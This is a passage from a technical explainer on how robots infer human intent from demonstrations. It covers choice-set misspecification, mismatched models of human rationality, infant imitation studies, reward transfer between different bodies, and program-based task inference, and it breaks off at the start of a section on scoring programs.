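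If the robot underestimates the person, it keeps every candidate reward it should, and possibly some it should rule out. This is because removing trajectories from the set can raise the demonstration's probability under a reward from 0 to 1 but never lower it. The true reward always survives, because the best trajectory in a large set is still the best in any smaller set that contains it. In the worst case, the robot's set contains only the demonstration, which is then the best under every reward, so the belief stays at the prior, as in the last row of the table. The robot can still learn later, whereas one that has given the true reward a probability of zero cannot recover.

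The guarantee for underestimation depends on the demonstrator being perfectly rational. With β = 5, someone who has full control of the cup and wants to empty it will stop at 75% in about one demonstration out of five. A robot that considers only 75% and 100% possible would then believe, with 78% confidence, that the person wanted to keep the coffee in. So with a noisy demonstrator, underestimation can mislead the robot as well as slow it down. The error is easier to correct, though, because about seven in ten of this person's demonstrations would empty the cup, and each of those would move the robot's belief back towards the truth.

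### Building a smaller choice set

Each demonstration shows the robot something the person can do, but waiting for more demonstrations may not reveal the person's whole choice set, because people demonstrate what they want rather than everything they could do. In an example from Jonnavittula and Losey, the user can either tilt a mug or turn it over completely. With β = 5, the chance that the user turns it over at least once in 50 demonstrations is at most 29%.

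Their method instead generates alternatives that the person could almost certainly have produced, by making each demonstration slightly worse or simpler in three ways:

- *Noisier.* The robot adds a small random deformation to the trajectory, as if the person had pressed the joystick up instead of right for a moment.
- *Sparser.* The robot looks for joystick inputs that produce a similar trajectory with less input overall, as if the person had paid less attention. It minimises the squared distance to the demonstration plus a penalty on the total size of the inputs.
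- *Steadier.* The robot looks for inputs that produce a similar trajectory but change little from one moment to the next, because it is easier to hold a joystick still than to keep correcting it. The penalty here is on the squared changes between successive inputs.

The robot assumes that the person's choice set consists of the demonstrations and these alternatives. If the alternatives spill more coffee than the demonstrations, the robot infers that the person was trying not to spill. It can then do better than the person by keeping the cup upright.

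Jonnavittula and Losey first tested this on simulated people with built-in limits. One steered around lava but could see only a small area, and another guided three race cars but could control only one at a time. Robots that assumed these people could do anything were overconfident, as the theory predicts, while robots that used the generated alternatives recovered the intended reward better.

In the user study, ten students used a two-axis joystick to control an arm with seven joints, and gave three to five demonstrations of each of three tasks. The experimenters made each task impossible to demonstrate properly. In one, the arm had to rotate around an obstacle to reach a waste bin, but the joystick controlled only the gripper's position. In another, participants had to stack a marker while the system added noise to the arm's motion. In the third, the coffee task, moving the arm across the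 table also tilted the cup. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, with every trajectory in its choice set, learned to reproduce the flawed demonstrations. Adding only the noisier alternatives was not enough to infer what people meant. The full method came closest to the true reward weights and produced nearly optimal motions, and participants rated it significantly higher than the other two methods.

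The study is small, and the robot was told in advance which features mattered, including the tilt of the cup. The method also assumes the person intended whatever a demonstration does better than its sloppier versions, so it needs tasks where sloppiness makes the important thing worse. Jonnavittula and Losey add that the settings for generating alternatives need tuning and may depend on the environment.

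*Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (Sagheb and Losey, 2025), later work from the same laboratory, applies a related idea to behaviour cloning. It replaces each demonstrated action with all the actions within a radius Δ of it, any of which the person may have meant. Training rewards the policy for confidently choosing any action within that radius. Because a neural network tends to give similar outputs in similar states, the policy learns actions that are consistent across the whole dataset and does not reproduce occasional slips. At Δ = 0 this is ordinary behaviour cloning, and at very large Δ the policy can ignore the data. Sagheb and Losey recommend values between 0.2 and 0.5, on a scale where the largest action has length 1, with higher values for less skilled teachers. In tests with 20 human demonstrators, one of which used a game of air hockey, the method learned more effective policies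 than other methods that use only recorded data.

This works well for errors that vary. It is less suitable for the coffee task, where every demonstration tilts the cup, because a steady tilt is already a simple and consistent explanation of the data. The alternatives also serve a different purpose here, since Sagheb and Losey's are actions the person may have intended, while Jonnavittula and Losey's are behaviours the person could have shown but rejected.

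### Choice-set errors that do no harm on average

The assumed set can also include some things the person couldn't do while leaving out others that they could. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) sorts choice-set errors into five classes, based on how the robot's set relates to the real one and whether the person could have shown the best behaviour found in either set.

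The experiments tested each class in 24 runs across four simulated grids containing lava and a goal. A simulated person showed the best path in their choice set, and the robot inferred the reward from that path while assuming an incorrect choice set. *Regret* is how much less true reward the robot earned than one that knew the real choice set, so a negative value means the error helped.

| Class | Robot's assumed set | Could the person show the best behaviour? | Mean regret | Standard deviation |
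|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Too small | Yes | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| A2 | Too large | Yes | −0.04 | 0.49 |
| A3 | Wrong in both directions | Yes | −0.001 | 0.60 |
| B2 | Too large | No | 0.228 | 0.64 |
| B3 | Wrong in both directions | No | 2.059 | 6.38 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so the error often made no difference to the robot's performance. The high mean in class B3 comes from a few very bad runs. The worst had a regret of 24.7, which accounts for half of the mean.

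The values for A1 and A2 cancel exactly, and Freedman and colleagues prove why. Take two choice sets, X and Y, from which the person would pick the same demonstration. If the real set is X and the robot assumes Y, it loses some reward compared with a robot that assumes X. If the real set is Y and the robot assumes X, it gains the same amount compared with a robot that assumes Y, because the demonstration is the same and the comparison is reversed. When both cases are equally likely, the expected regret is zero. An individual robot can still do badly, even though the gains and losses average out across many robots.

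This result doesn't apply to the joystick user. It holds only if the person would choose the same demonstration from either set, and someone who really had all the options the robot imagines would have kept the cup upright. When people are physically unable to show what they want, a robot that assumes they have the missing ability falls into class B2 or B3.

Class B3 is worse because the demonstration can be the worst item in the robot's set. In the second row of the table for the coffee example, the robot has left out the 100% spill. The user therefore appears to have picked the messiest option, and the robot's belief in "keep the coffee in" falls from 8% to 2%. Freedman and colleagues describe a simulated person who has only two poor paths and picks the one with slightly less lava. The robot's set lacks the other path but contains several shorter and safer ones, so the robot concludes that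 the person prefers long paths through lava.

People can also fail to consider options that are physically available to them. In another grid, the simulated person looked only at paths that end at the goal, because they took "goal" to mean the end of the task. One path avoided all the lava but ended elsewhere, so the person never considered it and demonstrated a long route through some lava. The robot assumed they had seen the safer path and rejected it, and its regret was 0.67.

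### Two pieces of opposite advice

Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a large choice set, while Jonnavittula and Losey recommend a small one. Their findings about confidence also conflict. In the grids, a set that was too small made the robot overconfident on average, and a set that was too large made it underconfident.

The difference in confidence comes from the assumptions. In Jonnavittula and Losey's proof, every probability is 0 or 1, so extra alternatives can only eliminate rewards. Freedman and colleagues' robot uses the Boltzmann formula with a finite β, so extra alternatives lower all the probabilities by different amounts and can leave the belief more evenly spread. Suppose the coffee user had spilled 50%. If the robot considers only 50% and 100% possible, its belief in "keep the coffee in" is 92%. If it adds the option of spilling nothing, the demonstration lies halfway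 between the extremes and the belief drops to 50%.

When the person can't show the best behaviour, a set that is too small gives lower mean regret in the grids (0.04) than one that is too large (0.228). But with 24 runs each, the standard errors are about 0.10 and 0.13, so the difference could be chance. Both kinds of error lead to much less regret than class B3. Freedman and colleagues prefer a large set because it is more likely to include everything the person could do, which makes B3 less likely. Jonnavittula and Losey's method also reduces this risk, by keeping close to what the person has already done and adding the worse options that they avoided. A small set chosen carelessly would not reduce the risk in either way.

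### Wrong assumptions about rationality

Even with the right choice set, the robot can be wrong about how people choose from it. In the coffee example, if the robot gets only β wrong, it learns too slowly or too quickly, but still in the right direction. When the set contains just the 75% and 100% spills, one demonstration gives "keep the coffee in" a probability of 56% at β = 1, 78% at β = 5 and 99% at β = 20.

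Systematic human errors can mislead a robot that doesn't model them correctly. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulates people with various biases and finds that some biases make behaviour more informative about the reward, provided that the robot knows the bias. It then replaces the correct model of each bias with a Boltzmann model at β = 10. In both randomly generated tasks and a driving simulation, using the wrong model harms the robot's inference far more than the biases themselves do. For example, a person who looks at most four steps ahead in a grid walks to a small reward nearby because they haven't noticed the larger one further away. A robot that assumes the person is far-sighted concludes that the nearby reward must be almost as good. This resembles a choice-set error because the person never considered the distant reward as an option.

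*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that an arbitrarily small error in the model of the demonstrator can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. But the reward error shrank consistently as the model came closer to what people did, both in experiments across several biases and environments and in an analysis of real human behaviour. The bad cases therefore seem to be unusual, and a better model is worth having even if it isn't perfect.

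### A true aim that is missing from the candidates

Suppose now that the user is an expert who spills 75% of the drink on purpose, because it is for a child and should fill a quarter of the cup. With all five spills in its choice set, the robot infers the aim "spill it" with 92% confidence, and when it carries a cup by itself it will try to empty it. The robot makes this mistake because neither of the aims it considers, "keep the coffee in" and "spill it", matches the user's, even though the choice set is correct and the user is behaving sensibly.

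Recent work deals with a milder version of the problem, in which the relevant feature is on the robot's list but the demonstrations provide little information about it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) detects such features by how much they vary. If someone always carries the cup at the same height but moves it at many different speeds, height probably matters to them, while their preferred speed is unclear. The robot explains in words what it is unsure about and asks for a demonstration that addresses it. In simulated tabletop tasks and a study with a real arm, these requests recovered the reward better than random ones. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses the same kind of detection to correct the robot's belief and to decide which pairs of behaviours to show people for comparison. It assumes that the robot has a list of candidate features, so it cannot find one that is missing.

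Demonstrations can also vary little because the person has limited control. If a joystick user spills 75% every time, a robot that infers preferences from low variation would mistake the spill for a firm preference. The robot therefore still needs to know what the person could have done.

### Detecting each error

The easiest error to notice is a choice set that leaves out something the person can do. If the person demonstrates a behaviour outside that set, the robot's assumptions were wrong. Freedman and colleagues recommend falling back on a safe default policy when this happens. Jonnavittula and Losey's method automatically adds every demonstration to the set, so a robot using it would have to keep a separate record of demonstrations that weren't already there.

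If the robot's set of possible demonstrations is too large, no real demonstration will be impossible under its model, but some may be improbable. For example, if the robot assumes five possible spills, three 75% spills in a row have a probability of only 0.9% even under "spill it", the reward it infers, because someone who wanted to spill coffee would usually empty the cup. With the correct set of two, their probability under "keep the coffee in" is 47%. The robot can notice the poor fit if it checks how probable the demonstrations are under its inferred reward, in addition to comparing rewards.

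A poor fit shows that something is wrong, but not what. The robot needs further tests to separate the possible causes:

- To test for *limited control*, it can ask the person to carry an empty cup upright with the same joystick. If they tilt this too, they probably couldn't have avoided the spill. It can also let them guide the arm by hand and see whether the tilt disappears.
- To test for *a wrong model of rationality*, it can set a task whose goal it already knows and in which the suspected bias would show, such as one with a small reward nearby and a larger one further away. It can then fit its model of the person to what they do.
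- If the person controls the arm well, plans sensibly on the known task and still spills exactly 75%, the likeliest remaining explanation is *a missing aim*. The robot should then ask what they want instead of requesting more demonstrations.

Comparisons avoid much of the difficulty. If the robot shows two motions and asks which is better, the choice set is those two motions, and the person needs no skill with the joystick. Suppose the robot that had only 8% confidence in "keep the coffee in" shows one motion that spills nothing and another that spills 75%. If the person picks the first, that one answer raises the robot's confidence to 78%.

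These checks may not help when a wrong explanation fits the demonstration well, as with the vase beside the wet floor. In that case, only changing the scene or asking the person directly would reveal their real reason.

### How people make the same judgement

People also have to interpret actions by others who were not free to act differently. In the best-known experiment on this, published in 2002, György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király showed 14-month-olds an adult who switched on a lamp by touching it with her forehead. Later, 69% of the infants used their own heads if the adult's hands had been free, but only 21% did if she had been holding a blanket around herself. The explanation at the time was that infants consider the adult's options. On this account, an adult with free hands must have had some reason to use her head, but one with busy hands had no choice, so the infant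 can use a hand instead.

Two of the original researchers have since revised this account. Király, Csibra and Gergely, in *Beyond rational imitation*, point out that the original version is hard to falsify because both copying and not copying count as rational. All the infants in the 2002 study also touched the lamp with their hands, usually first, so those who copied the head touch already had an easier method. In a new experiment, infants copied the head touch only when the adult had addressed them directly. Király and colleagues conclude that infants treat such a demonstration as a lesson about how people use the lamp, and ignore the parts that the adult's circumstances explain. On this view, what infants copy depends on both the adult's choice set and whether the adult is teaching.

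Other researchers doubt that infants reason about options at all. In *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants*, Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012) first reproduced the effect. Ten of 14 infants copied the head touch when the adult's hands were free, and 4 of 14 did when her hands were busy. The researchers then had the adult wear the blanket throughout a five-minute warm-up, so that the infants got used to it. Her hands were just as busy, but 11 of 15 infants now copied her. Beisert and colleagues conclude that the strange sight of an adult wrapped in a blanket had distracted the infants from the head touch.

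The effect also doesn't always appear. Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues (2017), in *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, tested 63 children and found copying rates of 46.2% with the hands visible and 45.9% with them covered. The margin of error on that difference is about 25 percentage points, so an effect as large as the original 48 points is very unlikely under their procedure. However, the adult in this study didn't say or show that she was cold, which may have made the reason for the blanket less clear.

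*Fourteen-month-olds adapt their imitative behavior in light of a model's constraints* (Gellén and Buttelmann, 2017) did find that the same infants copied an adult more when her hands were free than when they were busy. A follow-up, *Rational imitation declines within the second year of life* (2019), tested 293 children aged 18, 24 and 36 months, and no age group copied significantly more when the adult's hands were free. Older children copied more overall, whether the adult's hands were free or busy. Together, these studies are weak support for building robots on the idea that infants infer a demonstrator's choice set. Copying also measures what children decide to do, and a child may understand why an adult used her head and copy her anyway.

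Researchers can ask adults directly what another person was trying to do. *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (Shah, Saeed and colleagues, 2026) compares people's answers with a computer model called GenEA. The model simulates a body, the objects around it and gravity, and searches for plans that body could use to reach each possible goal. A plan's probability falls exponentially with the energy of its movements. This is the Boltzmann model with effort in place of reward, and the simulated body determines which plans are in the choice set.

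Each of three experiments had 60 participants. In the first, they saw someone pick up one or two blocks from a structure and judged which of two final structures that person wanted to build, or they saw the result and judged which blocks the person had picked up first. In the second, they judged whether someone had rearranged the blocks with one hand or two. When the simulated body could not make a rearrangement with one hand, the model gave its strongest possible answer for two hands. In the third, participants rated how difficult it would be to cross a row of platforms. The model's answers correlated with the average human answers at 0.88, 0.93 and 0.91. The correlations were weaker for a version without gravity and other physical effects. For example, both people and the full model rated light wooden platforms as harder to cross than heavy stone ones.

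These results suggest that adults consider what a body can do when they infer what someone wants. However, the participants judged people with ordinary abilities, so they never had to discover that a particular person couldn't keep a cup upright. A robot would need to learn this kind of thing about the joystick user. Shah and colleagues propose adjusting the simulated body to an individual's capabilities, but they haven't yet tested this.

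## Does a goal inferred from a human still hold for a robot's body?

A person opens a cupboard by pinching its small round knob. They can't hook the edge of the door because the gap is too narrow for a finger. A robot with smooth, thin steel jaws can hook the edge because its jaws fit into the gap, but they slip off the knob.

Two reward functions explain the demonstration. One gives 1 point for pinching the knob, and the other gives 1 point for an open door. For the person, pinching earns 1 point under both and hooking earns 0. With β = 2, the Boltzmann model therefore gives pinching a probability of 0.88 under either reward, so no number of demonstrations by this person can distinguish the two. The robot, however, will keep closing its jaws on the knob under the first reward and will try the gap under the second.

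A robot that copied the person's policy would also keep pinching. *Aligning Robot and Human Representations* (2023) gives the usual argument for learning a reward instead, which is that copied behaviour generalises poorly when the dynamics change. The cupboard example shows that this argument holds only when the reward isn't tied to the demonstrator's body, and a reward can be just as tied to it as a policy.

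### How a reward absorbs the demonstrator's dynamics

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a form of *reward shaping* that changes a reward without changing the best policy. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state and γ is the discount factor. Each state's Φ is added on arrival and subtracted on departure, so the agent's choices don't affect the sum of the added terms.

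In the cupboard example, suppose the person makes one move, receives the reward of the resulting state, and stops, with no discounting. Let the reward for an open door be shaped by Φ, which is 1 when the door is open and 0 otherwise. Pinching then earns 1 point immediately because it leads to the open door. When the episode ends, the person loses Φ = 1, which cancels the original point for the open door. The reward for pinching is therefore a shaped version of the reward for an open door.

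Shaping would be harmless if the robot computed the extra term from the results of its own actions, but it causes harm when the result is stored as a fixed score for each action. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write such a score as r(s, a) + γΦ(T(s, a)) − Φ(s), where T(s, a) is the state that follows action a under the demonstrator's dynamics. Because the reward now contains those dynamics, the extra term no longer cancels out for a robot whose dynamics differ.

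Inverse reinforcement learning can easily produce a reward like this. Fu and colleagues show that if an adversarial method can score states and actions freely, its ideal solution is the logarithm of the probability that the demonstrator takes each action, which is the demonstrator's policy in another form.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

Fu and colleagues' method, AIRL, alternates between two networks. A discriminator learns to distinguish the demonstrator's moves from the learner's, and the learner's policy practises until the discriminator can't tell them apart. The discriminator scores a move by

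f(s, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The function g depends only on the state, so it can't reward an action directly. The other two terms, which contain h, have the form of reward shaping and absorb whatever depends on the dynamics. After training, the robot keeps g and discards h.

The accompanying theorem assumes that the true and learned rewards both depend only on the state, and that the learned reward leads to optimal behaviour under the training dynamics. If those dynamics also meet a *decomposability* condition, the learned reward leads to optimal behaviour under any other dynamics. Two states are linked if the agent can reach both in one step from the same state, and the condition requires chains of such links to connect all states. The condition fails for an agent that must move one square up, down, left or right on a chessboard every turn, because no square leads to both a white and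 a black one. If the agent may also stand still, the condition holds.

*On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a different condition, rank(P − I) = |S| − 1, for a discount factor close to 1. P contains the probabilities of moving between states, I is the identity matrix and |S| is the number of states. The condition fails if the agent can get trapped in either of two separate groups of states.

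Fu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated four-legged "ant". They learned a reward from an ant running forwards, then shrank and disabled its two front legs and trained a new policy on that reward. The damaged ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, scoring 130.3 on average over five runs. A policy copied from the healthy ant with GAIL scored −58.8. Training on the true reward gave 315.5, so the policy trained on the learned reward reached about 41% of that score.

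Restricting the reward to states can lower performance when the body stays the same. On a simulated running cheetah, AIRL scored 1,839.8 with an unrestricted reward and 891.9 with a state-only one, although the difference was small on two of the other tasks. A state-only reward can't represent a preference about actions, such as saving effort.

The choice of state also matters. If the state includes finger positions, a state-only reward can again favour pinching, because "fingers around the knob" is then a state. In principle the theorem excludes this, because a person who valued the grip itself would sometimes hold the knob without opening the door. But a robot that has only five demonstrations may never observe such a case.

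### What a difference in dynamics can cost

Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, calculate how much a learner can lose if it doesn't know the demonstrator's dynamics. Both agents have the same states, actions and state-only reward. The learner knows how often the demonstrator visits each state and looks for a policy that produces the same visits with its own dynamics. Compared with learning from a demonstrator who shares its dynamics, it loses at most

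γ · R · d / (1 − γ)²,

where R is the largest absolute reward in any state. The mismatch d compares the two agents' probabilities for each next state, adds up the differences, and takes the largest sum for any state and action. It ranges from 0 to 2.

With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, total rewards lie between −10 and 10, so the largest possible loss is 20. A mismatch of d = 0.1 limits the loss to 9, but when d is above about 0.22 the bound exceeds 20 and is uninformative. In the cupboard example d is 2, because the same action always opens the door for one agent and never for the other. The bound is therefore useful when the mismatch is small, as for a car with slightly worn tyres, but not when a gripper learns from a hand.

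An example from Viano and colleagues shows where the loss comes from. A demonstrator heads for a state worth 1 per step but slips, with probability 0.1, into a trap worth −1 per step. The learner never slips, so to match how often the demonstrator visits each state, it has to enter the trap on purpose one time in ten, which reduces its total reward from 9 to 7.2.

The robust method adds an imaginary opponent during training. With probability 1 − α, the opponent makes the worst available move. If α is 0.9, the opponent's moves explain all the visits to the trap, and the learned policy always heads for the good state. Choosing α requires a rough idea of how much the demonstrator's and learner's dynamics differ. In grid tests, the robust method did better than the standard one when the demonstrator's dynamics were much noisier than the learner's, but sometimes slightly worse when they were not.

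The robot may also be unable to match the demonstrator's visits. In the bookshelf example, no policy can move the three-joint arm to positions beside the stack. If the robot knows the demonstrator's dynamics, it can avoid this problem by using those dynamics to infer the reward and using its own only to choose actions.

### What several different bodies reveal

Suppose a child also opens the cupboard. The child can't grip the knob but has fingers thin enough to fit in the gap, and hooks the door open. Hooking has a probability of 0.12 under the reward for pinching and 0.88 under the reward for an open door. If the two rewards were equally likely before, this one demonstration raises the probability of the open-door reward from 0.5 to 0.88. The adult's demonstrations could not do this, however many there were.

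*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives the general condition for identifying a reward from two demonstrators. With one demonstrator, Φ can take any value in each state. A second demonstrator with the same reward but different dynamics rules out every Φ that doesn't fit both. Together they determine the reward up to a constant if and only if a matrix built from both sets of dynamics has rank 2|S| − 1. The reward may depend on actions here, but the learner must know both policies completely.

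If part of the state changes independently of what anyone does, like the weather, no number of demonstrators is enough to infer what people want it to be. Someone who loves sunshine acts just like someone who doesn't, if neither can affect it. This matters if the robot can do more than the demonstrators. For example, people who can't adjust the heating in a room never reveal what temperature they want, so a robot that can adjust it can't learn from them what temperature to set.

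The rank condition can be misleading when the number of demonstrations is limited, as it is for any real robot. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) construct two demonstrators whose actions have almost no effect on what happens. The pair satisfies the rank condition, yet both demonstrators look nearly optimal under the exact opposite of their true reward. Under that reversed reward, an agent that can control its state will prefer the state the demonstrators wanted to avoid.

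Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no test with an angle θ, which measures how much the two demonstrators' dynamics differ in the shaping terms they leave undetermined. If both demonstrators are within ε of optimal under the learned reward, the robot's loss under any dynamics is at most a constant times ε/sin²(θ/2). For the same ε, this bound is about 33 times larger at 10° than at 60°. The theorem assumes that the demonstrators share a reward, choose actions with some randomness and reach every state. Its constants can be very large, since under the standard entropy model they grow exponentially with how far ahead the demonstrators plan.

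With a single demonstrator, the guarantee covers only similar dynamics, and more demonstrations can't remove all of the possible error. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested this on a grid, using demonstrators who faced north and east winds. When those winds were stronger, the learned reward worked better in a south wind. It also worked better in a windless grid where the commands were shuffled, so that each did what a different one had done before.

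In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose the dynamics for each demonstration. The learner first tries each option in turn, then picks the one expected to reveal most about the reward. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the bound on the learner's loss has two parts. The first shrinks in proportion to the number of demonstrations, apart from logarithmic factors. The second comes from aspects of the reward that matter under the new dynamics but that none of the available dynamics reveal, and more demonstrations don't reduce it.

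The table shows the worst-case loss, multiplied by 100, on 1,000 unseen dynamics after 100 demonstrations. The demonstrations came from sets of ten dynamics, which differed from one another by either similar or very uneven amounts.

| Method | Dynamics demonstrated | Loss, similar differences | Loss, uneven differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | One | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | One | 18.18 | 24.36 |
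| Robust imitation (one policy for all dynamics) | Several | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning, each in turn | Several | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning, most informative from the start | Several | 2.86 | 12.63 |

When all the demonstrations used one set of dynamics, the learned reward transferred worse than the copied policy. The reward could depend on actions, so one based only on states might have done better. When the differences between the dynamics were similar, demonstrating under several dynamics mattered much more than whether the learner inferred a reward or copied a policy. When the differences were uneven, inferring a reward was clearly better only if the learner also chose its demonstrations well.

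In a second experiment with 100 mazes, the learner that picked its own mazes did as well after 20 demonstrations as one that took the mazes in order did after 100. It often picked mazes with no route to any goal. A demonstrator who wanders at random in such a maze shows that they place the same value on every square they can reach.

Errors can also enter when the robot uses the reward. The usual procedure is to estimate a reward and then plan as if it were exact. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead solve the equations for both environments together. This cancels the first-order effect of errors in the equation for the demonstrator's reward, but errors from limited data about either environment remain. Tests in a simulator of sepsis treatment supported this comparison with the usual procedure.

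Their method requires the user to resolve the ambiguity about Φ in advance by fixing the average reward of the actions in each state. In the cupboard example, setting every average to zero gives a reward of 0.5 for pinching, −0.5 for hooking and 0 for an open door. The robot would pinch the knob even if it solved the equations exactly.

### Rewards learned from one body and used by another

The theorems above assume that the demonstrator and the robot have the same states and, in most cases, the same actions. A hand and a gripper don't, so researchers first need to describe the task in a way that fits both.

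In *XIRL*, Zakka, Zeng and colleagues (2021) learn a reward from videos of different bodies doing the same task. They train an image network to match each frame of one video to the most similar frame in another, then match that frame back to the first video. Training reduces the distance between the original frame and the frame this second match returns. The network learns to give similar descriptions to frames at the same stage of the task, whichever body appears in them. The reward increases as the description of the current image gets closer to the average description of the videos' final frames.

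In a simulated task, Zakka and colleagues had robots sweep three objects into a zone with a gripper or a stick of one of three lengths. They collected 1,000 demonstrations with each of these four bodies, and the gripper's took more than twice as long on average as the longest stick's. The reward learned from demonstrations also worked for bodies left out of its training. In some cases, robots with those bodies needed less practice with the learned reward than with the true reward, which came only at the end of each attempt. Zakka and colleagues also learned a reward from videos of people and used it to train a simulated robot arm to push an object.

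All of these demonstrations were successful. Mattson and Aribandi (2024) found that earlier methods struggle when some demonstrations are poor, and that human feedback helps (*Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations*). The struggle makes sense for a reward based on final frames, since the final frame of a failed attempt doesn't show the goal.

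Another approach is to write the reward's form by hand and take only the object's movement from the person. Lum, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Human-Robot Embodiment Gap*, record one video with a depth camera and track the object's position and orientation. A simulated arm with a multi-fingered hand then practises, with a reward of exp(−α · distance) at each moment. Distance is measured from the object's current pose to its pose at the same point in the video, and α sets how quickly the reward falls. The person's hand provides only a starting pose, so the robot can switch to a different grip.

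The resulting policies were tested on a real robot, on tasks that included pouring from a jug and putting a plate in a rack. They outperformed imitation learning with extra generated data by 68%, and they outperformed a method that replayed the demonstrated path, adjusted for the object's position, by 55%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because the policies also relied on a scan of the scene and extensive practice in simulation. A reward for following the object's path also retains some of the demonstrator's dynamics. If the person carries a book around a stack because that is easy for them, a robot that can only lift the book over the stack will score badly even if it shelves the book.

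*GenFlowRL* (2025) uses the movement of points on the object in a similar way. With five human-hand demonstrations for each of four tasks, its reward rose steadily as a real robot arm carried out matching movements. The researchers had prepared those movements in advance, so the test shows that the reward can track a real robot's progress, but not that a robot can learn from it.

### Do the person and the robot have the same reward?

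The theory assumes that only the dynamics differ between the demonstrator and the robot, but a person's reward can also reflect the needs of a human body. Someone taking a hot tray out of the oven wears a mitt to avoid being burned, and someone carrying a heavy pot uses both hands to keep their balance. A robot with a steel gripper and a strong arm may need neither precaution, but if it correctly learns the person's whole reward, it may still look for a mitt.

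One reply is that these costs belong to the person's body, not the task. On this view, the person maximises the task reward minus their bodily costs, and the robot should keep the task reward but subtract its own costs instead. Researchers who simulate human movement already write rewards this way. In *What Makes a Model Breathe?* (2025), the reward is a bonus for completing the task, minus separate penalties for distance from the target and for effort. However, the designers of a simulation choose these terms themselves, while a robot watching a person sees only the behaviour they jointly produce.

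The robot can separate the costs if the cost to the body changes while the task stays the same. Suppose a person carries trays, and putting on a mitt has a cost of 1. If the person wears the mitt because of heat, touching a tray with bare hands costs 3 when it is hot and 0 when it is cold. If the reason is hygiene, touching any tray with bare hands costs 3. With β = 1, the person uses the mitt for a hot tray with probability 0.88 under either explanation. For a cold tray, the probability of using bare hands is 0.73 under the heat explanation and 0.12 under the hygiene explanation. If the two explanations start out equally likely, seeing the person carry one cold tray with bare hands raises the probability of the heat explanation to 0.86.

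Watching more people carry hot trays doesn't help a robot separate the goal of the task from the need to avoid burns, because all people can be burned, even if their hands differ in size and strength. The results on multiple demonstrators are about identifying the reward that the demonstrators share, which here includes avoiding burns. A robot could instead learn from another robot with heatproof hands, or use separate knowledge of what hurts people.

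If the robot can't separate the costs, the damage may still be limited. A person who goes to the trouble of using a mitt looks slightly suboptimal at moving the tray. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend their guarantees to suboptimal demonstrators by adding an error term, as do Villin and colleagues, whose term is proportional to the demonstrator's shortfall. Small bodily costs should therefore do little harm, but a cost that determines how the person does the whole task could do a lot.

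A reward based only on objects, like that of Lum and colleagues, automatically leaves out most penalties specific to the demonstrator's body. It also leaves out preferences about how the robot moves, such as not reaching across someone's face to put down a plate. Engineers have to add penalties for the robot's own problems, such as overheating motors, because human demonstrations don't contain them.

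Some actions protect both the person and something else. Someone who carries a full pan of soup slowly may be avoiding a scald, a spill on the floor, or both, so a robot that can't be scalded should still go slowly if the floor matters. The person with the hot tray also uses a trivet, which protects the table rather than their hands. If the robot ignores everything the person did because of the heat, it will put the tray directly on the wooden table.

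## Can a robot infer the task from a few demonstrations and plan its own motion?

The trivet rule is conditional, since a hot tray goes on a trivet but a cold one can go straight on the table. Other tasks have an order, such as laying the cloth before the plates. A reward made of weighted features can express such rules only if someone has supplied the right features, but a few lines of code can state them directly. A robot could therefore treat a person's intent as a short program, search for the program that best explains the demonstrations, and run it in a new kitchen.

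*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) presents RIR, a system of this kind that learns from one to three demonstrations. After RIR chooses a program, a planner works out a new motion for each new scene rather than copying the demonstrated one.

### Intent as a program

RIR first converts the camera images into a list of objects with their shapes, positions and relations, such as "the spatula is on the table". A task program is a Python function that takes this list and returns a specification for the planner. The specification can include conditions to achieve, the order in which to achieve them, or constraints to respect along the way.

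Suppose the task is to put the utensils in a pot, upright and in order of size. The program picks the utensils from the list, sorts them by size and returns one upright placement for each. In a kitchen with a ladle and two forks, the same program returns three placements. The robot never receives the task in words, so it has to find this program from the demonstrations alone.

The planner is a *task-and-motion planner*. It first chooses a strategy, a sequence of steps such as "pick up the cup, place the cup on the table". It then searches for grasps, positions and collision-free paths that carry out those steps, and revises the strategy if it can't find them.

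The search for a program combines this planner with a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and here writes code:

1. The vision-language model receives the demonstrations and writes several candidate programs. Its prompt asks for short, general ones.
2. The planner scores each program by how rational the demonstrations would be if that program were the demonstrator's intent.
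3. The model receives the scores, along with comments on what went wrong, and writes new candidates.
4. After a few rounds, the robot keeps the program with the highest score and runs the planner on it in the new scene.

In one run, a person put fruit in a bowl and then utensils in a cup. An early candidate reversed the order and scored 0, and the planner's comment identified the stage that came too soon. Another candidate had the right order and scored 0.08. The model then added a constraint that the utensils stand upright, which raised the score to 0.12.

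The vision-language model supplies the system's prior over programs. A program the model never writes effectively has a prior of zero, although the model may still write it in a later round.

### Scoring a program against strategies nobody used

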